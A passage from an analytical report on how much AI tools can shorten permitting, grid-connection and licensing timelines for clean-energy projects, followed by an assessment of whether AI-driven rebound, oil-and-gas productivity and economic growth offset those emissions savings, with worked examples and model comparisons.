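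The table shows how long each stage typically takes. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, and MISO runs much of the grid in the central US. The figures for permits, finance, construction and planning a line are rules of thumb. Stages overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total.

| Stage | Wind or solar farm | Long-distance power line |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 1–3 years | 3–10 years |
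| Grid studies or planning | 1–2 years in PJM's new process; 3–4 years in MISO in early 2025 | 1–3 years |
| Equipment orders | 2.5–4 years for a large transformer | 2–3 years for cables, over 5 for direct-current cables |
| Finance | 6–12 months | 1–2 years |
| Construction | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |

The IEA estimated in 2023 that new power lines often take 5–15 years to complete. Permits are the main cause of delay, especially in rich countries, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line designed to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and started construction in 2023.

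Waiting for equipment has become a serious delay too. Large transformers now take up to four years to arrive, twice as long as in 2021, the IEA found. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the average US wait at 128 weeks, but the law firm Foley & Lardner traces that figure to a survey from the second quarter of 2025. The same survey found an average wait of 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage to that of the grid. Demand for these transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, pv magazine (2026) reports.

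Gas plants face an even longer wait, because a large turbine takes about five years to deliver, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Utility Dive. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) names AI data centres as one cause of the backlog. AI is therefore lengthening some of the delays its supporters hope it will shorten, because data centre operators and power developers compete for the same factory slots.

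### How much a faster stage saves

If AI speeds up one part of a project, the speed-up of the whole project is:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part takes, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose an invented technology needs 12 years from first idea to first commercial plant, and research takes 2 of them, so p is 2/12. If AI makes the research ten times faster:

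S = 1 ÷ (10/12 + 0.2/12) = 1.18

The total falls from 12 years to 10.2. Even instant research would leave 10 years. Halving the time for everything else, with no change to the research, would cut the total to 7 years.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. If a permit takes two years, a transformer takes three years to arrive, and a developer applies for one and orders the other on the same day, a faster permit saves no time. But many developers can't afford to order the transformer until they have the permit. The two stages then take five years, and halving the permit time saves a year.

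The formula also describes a single project, and its result may not hold for a whole region. Suppose a grid operator approves 10 GW of new plants a year, but factories deliver only enough transformers for 8 GW. If AI doubles the approvals, the region still gets 8 GW a year, and more developers wait for transformers.

AI is most likely to help where a project is waiting for an analysis or a document. The table sorts the main delays on that basis.

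| Delay | What AI could speed up | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Connection studies | Checking applications, building grid models, finding overloads | Developers who drop out; construction of upgrades |
| Environmental reviews | Finding earlier studies, sorting comments, drafting | Field surveys, consultation, lawsuits |
| Nuclear licences | Drafting and cross-checking documents | Test data and the regulator's judgement |
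| Transformers and turbines | Factory design and scheduling | Limited factory space, materials and skilled workers |
| Finance | Assessing a project's risks | Interest rates; finding a buyer for the power |
| Local consent | Comparing sites and explaining plans | The decision of residents and councils |

### Google's tool for connection requests

PJM's work with Google is the best-known attempt to shorten the queue with AI. In *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid*, Google promised that the tools would allow new capacity "to come online far faster". The first tool, HyperQ, comes from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. It checks that each application meets the requirements and flags errors, such as missing proof that the developer controls the land.

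Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article Google paid for, says HyperQ takes minutes to do checks that normally take weeks. The claim is plausible because some applications are 6,000 pages long. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* also says PJM and the utility Duke Energy are having success with AI in parts of the process. But PJM hasn't finished measuring the effect. In August 2026, it said it would evaluate HyperQ throughout its current round of studies (*Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026).

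Applications closed on 27 April, and PJM announced on 3 August that 715 of the 811 proposals had qualified. If HyperQ had made the screening instant, it would have saved at most about 14 weeks, or 6% of the median 4.8 years between joining the queue and starting up. That would be useful, but most of the wait comes after screening.

Speeding up the queue also doesn't necessarily make it cleaner, because HyperQ checks paperwork for gas plants as readily as for wind farms. Gas makes up 99.8 GW of the 201.5 GW in PJM's current round, while solar and wind make up less than 16 GW, not counting solar farms that include batteries.

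### Faster studies in the central US

The most detailed figures on time saved come from SPP, which runs the grid in the Great Plains. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the seven main US grid regions for Advanced Energy United. It reports that new software at SPP cut the average time to take in an application from ten hours to five, and that automation cut the time to build a study's grid model from 12 weeks to two.

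Five hours for each of the 345 projects in SPP's latest group comes to about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one engineer. The ten weeks saved on the model matter more, because every project in the group has to wait for the model. Ten weeks is about 13% of SPP's planned 18-month study cycle.

Software from the company Pearl Street took ten days to reproduce a large study that had taken the grid operator MISO two years by hand, with largely similar results, according to a federal energy regulator's letter quoted by Utility Dive. Westphal's *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* reports that the program found more than 99% of the grid constraints that MISO's existing software had identified. The program is mainly a fast solver for the physics of power flows, so much of the speedup comes from better conventional computing rather than AI.

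MISO's queue still runs late. Its 2022 and 2023 study rounds fell behind schedule again after MISO began using the software, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. By June 2026, MISO had announced further delays to all its active rounds, Campbell and colleagues report.

Withdrawals help explain why projects can spend several years in a queue even when a study can take ten days. Suppose ten projects share a $100 million grid upgrade, at $10 million each. If four drop out, the other six owe $16.7 million each. If two of those can't afford it and also leave, the remaining four owe $25 million each. The operator has to redo its study after each round of withdrawals, and developers need time to decide whether to stay. Software shortens the calculations, but it can't make developers' decisions or reverse withdrawals.

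Quick calculations could still help indirectly by giving developers a reliable cost estimate before they apply, so that fewer join the queue just to find out the price. Campbell and colleagues warn that the opposite could happen if developers can't reproduce the software's results, which would leave them less certain of their costs.

Changes to the rules may save more time than the software. From 2027, SPP plans to charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt for grid capacity that it has planned in advance, and it expects this to cut the process from at least 12 months to 180 days. PJM has asked regulators to approve a plan that would cut its studies from two years to one, mainly by studying power plants and large customers together and requiring financial commitments earlier (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Both figures are projections.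 Miller, writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the PJM plan would slow connections down.

Interconnection.fyi credits federal rule changes from 2023 for the recent fall in waiting times. Projects that withdrew in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months in 2024, so developers are giving up on weak projects sooner. AI can't explain much of the fall to 4.8 years, because the typical project that started up in early 2026 joined the queue in 2021, and most of its studies were probably complete before these tools existed.

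Finishing the interconnection studies quickly doesn't guarantee that a project will start operating soon. In October 2026 PJM approved two battery projects and a gas plant expansion under a new fast track, but it doesn't expect them online until mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). The developer of a $2 billion gas plant on an earlier fast track asked to change the project after running into the turbine shortage (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). Regulators refused the request.

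### Environmental reviews

US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Many wind and solar farms on private land need only state and local permits, but large power lines often cross federal land and need a full environmental impact statement. A 2023 law gives agencies two years to complete one, though they can extend the deadline.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built AI tools for these reviews and tested them with several agencies. One tool sorts public comments by topic. The lab's *PermitAI* reports that in more than ten real cases, this tool cut the time needed by an average of 94% and grouped the comments much as experts did. A tool for searching 140,000 past documents made research about 50% more efficient.

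Drafting has improved much less. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test, run with OpenAI, of AI agents on 102 drafting tasks from real impact statements. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. The drafts still needed human oversight. Newer models can probably save more.

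These figures describe tasks, not whole reviews. The next table applies them to a hypothetical two-year review.

| Part of the review | Before AI (months) | Time saved | With AI (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Sorting comments | 1 | 94% | 0.1 |
| Drafting | 6 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Field surveys, consultation, checks and decisions | 15 | 0% | 15.0 |
| Total | 24 | 12% | 21.2 |

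If drafting became almost instant, the review would take about 16 months. To cut the time much further, agencies would have to shorten the surveys and consultations. A survey of nesting birds has to wait for the nesting season, and a community needs time to read a plan before it can respond.

Opponents can use AI too. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that a British service called Objector was using it to write objections to planning applications. If agencies receive ten times as many detailed objections, a tool that sorts them in minutes may only keep the delay from growing.

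### Nuclear licences

An application to build a reactor can run to thousands of pages, and much of it restates design data in the form regulators require. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports for these applications, and people then check the drafts. The work suits language models because the facts already exist in other documents. But the announcement only described what the tool should do and didn't report that anyone had obtained a licence sooner.

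Drafting is only part of the time licensing takes. The regulator also has to judge whether the safety case is sound, and a mistake in a fluent AI draft could add more time than the draft saved. Reviews can also speed up for other reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, while Congress and the White House were pressing it to work faster. Researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from that pressure before crediting AI with a shorter review.

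The nine months saved are also a small part of the project's timeline. TerraPower submitted its application in 2024 and has aimed to start the reactor around 2030, so construction and fuel supply take up most of the time.

### Money, consent and politics

Many clean projects have finished the studies that AI could speed up but still aren't under construction. PJM has signed connection agreements for 51 GW of power plants, but says many are not going ahead or are waiting for state permits and equipment. Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* reports that more than 50 GW of solar, wind and battery projects can now connect.

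Interest rates matter more for wind and solar than for gas, because developers pay most of the cost up front. For a hypothetical wind farm that costs $1.5 million per megawatt, lasts 25 years and has a load factor of 35%, repaying the construction cost takes about $31 per MWh at an interest rate of 4% and about $46 at 8%. To cancel that increase, better engineering would have to cut the construction cost by almost a third.

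According to Campbell and colleagues, at least 30% of large US wind and solar projects failed at the siting stage between 2018 and 2023, largely because of community opposition and local rules. Better forecasts of noise or bird deaths may reassure some residents, but others object to the view or to losing farmland, and analysis can't refute those objections.

National policy can change the grid connection queue faster than software can. After the US cut short its tax credits for wind and solar power in July 2025, the number of gas projects joining the Texas queue each month rose by 150% and renewable projects withdrew, according to Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026). Nationwide, projects with 450 GW of capacity left the queue in the second half of 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes this at least partly to the tax law,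 though many projects in the MISO and SPP grid regions also reached decision deadlines at that time.

Existing equipment is another obstacle, because a new technology has to cost less than running what the owner already has. Suppose a new solar farm with batteries can supply power for $45 per MWh and a new gas plant for $60. Anyone building a plant would choose solar, but the owner of an existing gas plant has already paid for it and would keep running it for $35 per MWh. An AI tool can quickly calculate the carbon price that would change this, but only a government can impose it. If the old plant emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, a price above $25 a tonne would make its power more expensive than the solar farm's.

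Households replace equipment slowly too. If every new car sold from tomorrow were electric and cars lasted 16 years, about half the cars on the road would still burn fuel eight years later. A better battery developed with AI would help sell electric cars, but it wouldn't get the old cars off the road sooner unless it made replacing them cheaper than continuing to drive them.

### Could AI loosen these limits too?

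Optimists can reply that this view of AI is too narrow. Robots could build power plants faster, cheaper engineering could avoid the need for scarce equipment, and better analysis could help governments design policies that voters accept. All three are plausible, but the evidence is weaker for each than for the one before.

Robots already install solar panels. The US power company AES said in 2024 that its robot, Maximo, could do this in half the time and at half the cost. Mounting panels is only part of building a solar farm. If mounting takes 4 months of a 15-month project, halving that time saves at most 2 months. The robot could be more valuable where workers are scarce, since a developer could build several farms at once.

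Engineering that avoids new equipment may be the most promising route. Campbell and colleagues report that, according to California's grid operator, automatic schemes for relieving overloads have made room for about 21 GW of new connections. When a line fails, these schemes react within moments, for example by disconnecting a power plant, so the operator doesn't have to build a backup line. They don't depend on AI, and California is starting to find them too complex to keep adding. But software that quickly searches thousands of combinations could help other regions find similar opportunities.

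The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that projects with more than 2,500 GW of capacity, including storage and large customers such as data centres, are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term. Much of this projected gain depends on regulators changing the rules. Under such rules, a developer might accept a connection that lets the grid operator cut the plant's output on the busiest days.

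Factories could also use AI to raise production of transformers. The IEA reports that venture capital for AI in industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025, but this is evidence of investors' expectations rather than of results in factories. Manufacturers also need to expect lasting demand before they build new plants, because a sudden fall in data centre orders would leave those plants idle.

The most relevant experiment on consent comes from Google DeepMind. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* that an AI mediator helped groups of British people find common ground on divisive political questions. Participants preferred its summaries to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. That is encouraging, but the participants were not being asked to accept pylons near their homes. A trial in communities where a wind farm is planned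 would be much more informative.

The case for better policy analysis is the weakest, because carbon prices rarely stall for lack of analysis. Economists have recommended them for decades, and governments hesitate because voters dislike higher fuel bills. AI could help design rebates that leave most households better off, and could show each household what it would gain. No government has yet credited such a tool with getting a climate law passed.

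### What would show that a whole project got faster

In June 2026 Campbell and colleagues found no strong evidence yet that connecting to the US grid had become faster. Newer figures from Interconnection.fyi suggest that it has, but they don't show why. To find out, researchers would need records that follow each project from first application to the day it starts supplying power, with dates for the permits, the connection agreement, the transformer order and the start of construction. The records would also have to include projects that failed.

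In PJM's last full round of interconnection studies, the three phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to its *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). Comparing these times with those from the current round will show whether the studies got faster, but not whether HyperQ was responsible, because PJM changed its rules at the same time.

A fairer test would compare grid operators that adopt a tool at different times. Randomly assigning individual applications to the tool wouldn't work well, because all the projects in a group move to the next phase together. If the time from application to operation typically varies by about two years, researchers would need roughly 250 finished projects with the tool and 250 without it to detect a saving of six months. They would need more if projects in the same region share delays. Because four out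 of five projects drop out, researchers would have to start with at least 2,500 applications.

It will take years to learn whether AI has cut emissions this way. PJM expects to finish its current round in 2028, and many of those projects will then have to wait for transformers and construction. If AI gets a 200 MW wind farm running six months earlier and the farm replaces gas power, it avoids about 120,000 tonnes of CO2, but it avoids none if the farm spends those six months waiting for a transformer.

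## Will AI-driven growth and fossil fuel use cancel the savings?

AI can cut emissions by, for example, helping a wind farm start up six months early or a cement kiln burn 2% less fuel. But total emissions can still rise if AI also makes driving cheaper, increases oil extraction and speeds up economic growth. Nobody has measured the combined size of these effects. By 2035 they could cancel the savings from AI tools or leave much of them intact. In one model, AI raises global emissions in 2100 by 23% or 80%, depending on how much it speeds up growth. Both figures assume that data centres will still cause a lot of carbon emissions then.

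### How rebound works

Suppose software cuts the fuel a delivery company burns per kilometre by 10%. Deliveries become cheaper, customers order more, and the vans drive 3.3% further. The company now burns 0.9 × 1.033 = 93% as much fuel as before. Efficiency saved 10%, cheaper use brought back 3 percentage points, and the net saving is 7%. Economists call this a rebound of 30%:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving) = 1 − 7/10 = 30%

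If the vans drove more than 11% further, the rebound would exceed 100% and the company would burn more fuel than before. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) also describes indirect rebound, in which people spend the money or time they save on something else that uses energy, and economy-wide rebound, in which AI changes production and consumption across whole economies. It calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms by which AI can harm the environment. But the existence of rebound does not show that it usually exceeds 100%.

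A 30% rebound would reduce the IEA's potential saving of 1.4 Gt in 2035 to about 1 Gt. A 75% rebound would shrink it to 350 Mt, the emissions the agency expects from data centres that year. Rebound is probably small for cement, because builders won't pour much more concrete when a kiln's fuel bill falls by 2%. It is likely to be larger for travel, because many people would go further or more often if it were cheaper or easier.

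### Self-driving cars and public transport

A self-driving car also saves its passengers' time, because they can work or sleep on the way. To test how people might respond, Mustapha Harb and colleagues at the University of California gave 43 households in the Sacramento area a free chauffeur for a week or two. The households' cars travelled 60% further in total, and more than half of the increase came from trips with no household member on board. Trips by public transport fell by 70%. The experiment probably overstates the effect of driverless taxis, because passengers would have to pay for those, but it shows where the extra traffic could come from.

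The effect of driverless taxis on emissions depends on what passengers would have done otherwise. In this invented example, an electric driverless taxi service carries 100 passengers 10 km each. It drives 1.4 km for every kilometre it carries a passenger, uses 0.18 kilowatt-hours per kilometre and charges from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. A petrol car emits 180 grams per kilometre. Buses run with or without these passengers.

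| What the 100 passengers would have done | CO2 avoided (kg) | CO2 from the taxis (kg) | Net change (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drive petrol cars | 180 | 101 | −79 |
| 50 drive petrol cars, 30 take the bus, 20 stay at home | 90 | 101 | +11 |
| The same mix, with a grid half as dirty | 90 | 50 | −40 |

The saving in the last row comes from electric motors and a cleaner grid, not from AI. If the 50 drivers would otherwise have used their own electric cars on the dirtier grid, the driverless service would add 65 kg. Google includes Waymo's driverless taxis among the products that help others avoid emissions, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on what it assumes riders would otherwise have used.

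### AI in oil and gas

Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, which map rock layers with reflected sound waves, and to choose drilling sites, steer drills and adjust pumps. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help raise output in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. This was a target, not a measured result. Burning that much oil would emit about 7 Mt of CO2 a year, at roughly 0.4 tonnes per barrel.

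ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, reported in 2024 that its AI tools had created $500 million of value in a year and avoided up to 1 Mt of CO2 over two years. *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions* (Hofmann, 2026) gives further examples of companies that use AI to boost production. These examples are good evidence that companies have adopted AI, but they don't show how much oil would have stayed in the ground without it, because the companies used computer models and sensors long before.

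The peer-reviewed study *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (Martin, August 2026) estimates that AI-driven productivity gains at fossil fuel companies would raise global emissions by nearly 5%. That would be about 1.9 Gt a year at today's fossil CO2 emissions of 38.2 Gt, which is more than the IEA's 1.4 Gt of potential savings.

A 5% increase in fossil CO2 would require a large change in the market. Oil and gas cause a little over half of fossil CO2, so if the whole increase came from them, the world would have to burn almost 10% more of them. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by 0.3%, prices would have to fall by roughly a quarter. This is possible over several decades, partly because demand responds more strongly to prices over that time, but it would require much more than better pumps at a few fields. The 5% is best treated as a projection of what could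 happen if AI cut costs across the industry.

### How to count the emissions from extra oil

An extra barrel from one company does not mean that the world burns a whole extra barrel. It slightly lowers the price, so other producers pump less and customers buy more. For a small increase in supply:

extra oil burned per extra barrel supplied = demand response ÷ (demand response + supply response)

Each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. If demand responds by 0.3% and supply by 0.6%, the result is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or one third of a barrel.

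Suppose an oil company produces 100 million barrels a year and emits 30 kg of CO2 per barrel in its own operations. AI cuts this to 27 kg and helps the company produce 5 million more barrels.

| What the calculation includes | Change in emissions (Mt of CO2) |
|---|---|
| The company's own operations | −0.17 |
| Operations and the burning of the extra oil | +1.84 |
| Both, minus the oil that other producers no longer sell | +0.40 |

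The company can truthfully report that AI cut its operating emissions, even though world emissions rose by 0.4 Mt. Campaigners sometimes use the second figure, which overstates the increase because it ignores other producers. The third figure best measures the effect on the climate, but it depends on market responses that economists can only estimate. For gas, the calculation must also include what the gas replaces. Extra gas can lower emissions if it displaces coal and little methane leaks, but it raises them if it displaces wind power.

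Technology companies' emissions reports generally leave out emissions from the extra oil their software helps customers sell. Yet Google publishes an estimate of the emissions its customers avoid, 41 Mt. Companies could reasonably leave out both, but one that takes credit for its customers' savings should also count the emissions its tools help them add.

### A climate model with AI in it

Ye and colleagues looked beyond individual industries by adding AI to DICE, a well-known integrated assessment model that William Nordhaus first developed in the 1990s. In DICE, a hypothetical planner weighs growth against the damage from warming when choosing how much to consume and invest in each period.

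In the extended model, AI affects emissions and the economy in five ways:

- It speeds up innovation, with diminishing returns because new ideas become harder to find.
- It replaces workers with machines, which increases the share of income that goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment).
- AI's own equipment causes emissions, including those from manufacturing it.
- AI applications cut emissions throughout the economy at no extra cost.
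- AI helps people adapt, which reduces the damage from a given amount of warming.

Before any costly climate policy, the model calculates emissions as:

emissions = (1 − share saved by AI applications) × (ordinary capital × its carbon intensity + AI capital × its carbon intensity)

Carbon intensity here means the CO2 emitted per dollar of capital. A larger economy has more capital, so it emits more unless carbon intensity falls fast enough.

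Ye and colleagues considered two growth paths. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and the internet did. In the other, it starts a new industrial revolution. Both paths assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100.

| In 2100, with weak climate policy | DICE without the added AI effects | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
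|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra emissions from computing (GtCO2) | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra emissions from a larger economy (GtCO2) | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Savings from AI applications (GtCO2, implied) | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total emissions (GtCO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

On the computing-like path, emissions in 2100 are 23% higher but warming increases by only 0.1°C, because most of the extra CO2 comes late in the century. On the industrial-revolution path, output per person eventually doubles about every 17 years instead of every 39, and warming increases by 0.8°C.

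Ye and colleagues also calculated that, to offset AI's other effects, AI applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% on the computing-like path and 90% on the industrial-revolution path. The first figure roughly matches the projected emissions for 2100, which would be 84.5 Gt without the savings and would need a 27% cut to return to 61.8 Gt. The same calculation gives only 50% for the industrial-revolution path, so the 90% probably reflects a stricter condition, such as offsetting AI's emissions throughout the century.

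### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The DICE baseline looks high. It has emissions of 61.8 Gt in 2100, whereas Mobir and colleagues project an average of 47.3 GtCO2e, with a 90% range of 31.4–65.6, and warming of 2.9°C. The IEA's finding that CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 also fits poorly with a baseline that keeps rising. But a peak doesn't guarantee a rapid fall. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports that fossil fuel demand falls only slightly in four of the agency's five scenarios. If AI raised emissions by the same percentages from the lower baseline, it would add 11 or 38 Gt in 2100 instead of 14 or 49.

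The more serious problem is that the model has no separate energy sector, so it can't represent a grid that replaces coal with solar power or a data centre that buys clean electricity. Each type of capital has a carbon intensity that falls at a set rate. The carbon intensity of AI capital falls faster than that of the rest of the economy until 2050, and at the same rate after that.

This makes the computing emissions hard to believe. At today's carbon intensity of 0.36 tonnes per MWh, emitting 9.9 Gt would take about 27,500 TWh of electricity, nearly as much as the whole world uses now. The IEA's figures imply that the carbon intensity of data centres' electricity will fall by about 3.6% a year until 2030. If that decline continued to 2100, emitting 9.9 Gt would then take more than 400,000 TWh. Making chips and buildings would account for part of the 9.9 Gt, but those emissions should fall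 too as factories switch to clean power.

The model only partly includes progress in clean technology. Ye and colleagues set the savings from AI applications at 3 Gt in 2035, midway between the estimates by Stern's team and the IEA, and capped them at 10% of emissions. By 2100 the savings are close to that cap. All other improvement in carbon intensity follows a path that AI can't change. In the model, AI can therefore speed up innovation across the economy but not specifically in batteries, clean steel or fusion, where Amodei expects it to help the climate most. On the other hand, the 3 Gt figure assumes much wider adoption than anyone has demonstrated.

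The table shows how much these choices matter on the computing-like path. Its values come from simple arithmetic on the published figures and do not include feedbacks within the model.

| Changed assumption | Emissions in 2100 (GtCO2) | Effect of AI (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | +14.4 |
| AI applications save 20% instead of 10% | 67.6 | +5.8 |
| Computing causes no emissions | 67.1 | +5.3 |
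| Both | 59.7 | −2.1 |

Both changes together would make AI reduce emissions, but neither would alone. On the industrial-revolution path, though, emissions would still be about 5 Gt above the baseline even with both changes. The conclusion that AI raises emissions is therefore fragile if growth is modest, but much more robust if growth is explosive and climate policy stays weak.

### What climate policy changes

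Ye and colleagues also ran the model with the carbon tax that best balances the costs of climate change against the costs of cutting emissions. Warming this century then reaches 2.8°C on the computing-like path and 3.3°C on the industrial-revolution path, compared with 2.6°C without the added AI effects. AI still increases warming, partly because a richer economy emits more and partly because AI reduces the damage from warming, so the best tax allows more warming.

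Under a firm 2°C limit, AI does not push warming any higher, but a fast-growing economy has to cut emissions sooner. The model's cost for a tonne of CO2 in 2050 is $222 without the added AI effects, $226 on the computing-like path and $677 on the industrial-revolution path. Governments would need far more political support for a cost of $677.

Climate policy doesn't have to hold back AI. On the model's computing-like path, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 3.3% under weak policy and 3.7% under the 2°C limit. On the other path, it rises from 5.1% to 12.7% because less climate damage makes investment more profitable. Even under weak policy, climate costs cancel only a fifth to a quarter of AI's benefits to consumption. But with one of the higher damage estimates Ye and colleagues tested, climate costs slightly exceed the benefits on the computing-like path.

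A carbon price can also limit rebound. If efficiency cuts the cost of driving a kilometre from 10 cents to 9, a one-cent tax restores the old cost and removes the incentive to drive more. Under a binding cap on emissions, extra driving instead raises the price of permits, and someone else covered by the cap has to emit less.

### The IEA's smaller estimate

In April 2026 the IEA published its own estimate of how AI-driven growth would affect energy use, based on economic modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD started with experiments on how much faster people work with AI, applied the gains to each country's industries and traced the effects through trade. It found that AI could raise world output in 2035 to 1.3–3.8% above the baseline.

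The IEA then used separate energy models for each major economy. Spencer and Singh report that energy demand would rise by 0.9–2.6%, or 6–19 EJ. The low end is roughly what the United Kingdom uses in a year, and the high end is roughly what Japan uses. The IEA's summary gives the increase as 1–4%, but that looks like the rounded range for economic output, so 0.9–2.6% is the safer figure.

Energy demand rises less than output because much of the growth is in rich countries and in services such as finance and software. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has grown by a quarter. With AI-driven growth at the top of the IEA's range, these countries' total energy demand would stay at its current level instead of declining. In poorer countries, where people more often spend extra income on a first car or air conditioner, demand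 would rise by 16% instead of 13%.

The evidence on productivity is less settled than the chapter suggests. It cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as showing that programmers completed tasks 19% faster with AI, but the study found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with it. AI has improved a lot since then, and the error may not affect the OECD's calculation.

If CO2 emissions rose in proportion to energy demand, the extra growth would add about 0.3–1.0 Gt in 2035. The increase would be smaller if clean power met most of the new demand, but according to the Energy Transitions Commission, clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025.

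The IEA has separate estimates for each of AI's main effects on energy use.

| Effect in 2035 | Energy (EJ) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, including non-AI computing | +2.5 to +6 | Equipment shipments and tracking of individual projects |
| AI-driven economic growth | +6 to +19 | Economic models with uncertain assumptions |
| Savings from existing AI tools | −13.5 | Case studies, assuming wide adoption and no rebound |

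Spencer and Singh warn against adding these estimates up to get a net effect, because they differ greatly in certainty and the baseline may already include some AI-driven growth. As a check on orders of magnitude, the total would range from a reduction of about 5 EJ to an increase of about 12 EJ, so even the direction of AI's effect on energy use in 2035 is uncertain.

### Why the two estimates differ

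Much of the difference comes from the period each study covers. The IEA looks nine years ahead, while Ye and colleagues let faster growth accumulate until 2100. Their computing-like path raises output per person by only about 4% by 2050, close to the top of the OECD's range for 2035, and by 14% by 2100. The IEA's analysis includes nothing like their industrial-revolution path.

The models also differ in how much growth raises energy demand or emissions. In the IEA's estimate, each extra 1% of output raises energy demand by about 0.7%. On the computing-like path in DICE, 14% more output per person raises emissions by about 21%, or 1.5% for each 1% of extra output, before counting the savings from applications. Emissions rise faster than output there because they depend on the amount of capital, which automation increases faster than output. If emissions rose by only 0.7% for each extra 1%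 of output, AI's net effect in 2100 would be about 8 Gt instead of 14 Gt.

The IEA compares its cases with a scenario based on today's policy settings, in which energy demand in advanced economies is already falling. It says energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. In DICE, policy stays weak until 2100, which can't be ruled out, though few governments would plan for it.

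### What to watch

World output alone won't soon show which growth path the world is on, because the OECD's range amounts to an extra 0.1–0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which an oil shock or a recession could easily hide. But if growth in output per person rose towards 4% and stayed there for a decade, the industrial-revolution path would become much more credible.

A more useful early test is to measure how much energy the extra growth requires. Researchers could compare countries and industries that adopt AI at different speeds and see how fast energy use rises relative to output. If energy use rose about 0.7 times as fast as output, that would support the IEA's approach. If emissions rose faster than output, that would support the DICE result, especially if companies were also buying more machines to replace workers.

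Tracking the carbon intensity of data centres should answer the question sooner. If it keeps falling by 3–4% a year or more, the computing term in DICE is far too high. If on-site gas plants stop the decline, the estimate becomes more plausible, at least for the next few decades.

Measuring AI's effect on oil production requires production records from before and after companies adopt a tool, and from similar fields without it. Researchers would also need to know how much the tool lowered the cost of producing a barrel, since that determines how prices and other producers respond. To measure the effect of driverless taxis, a city could offer discounted rides to randomly chosen households and record all their travel, including any drop in bus trips.
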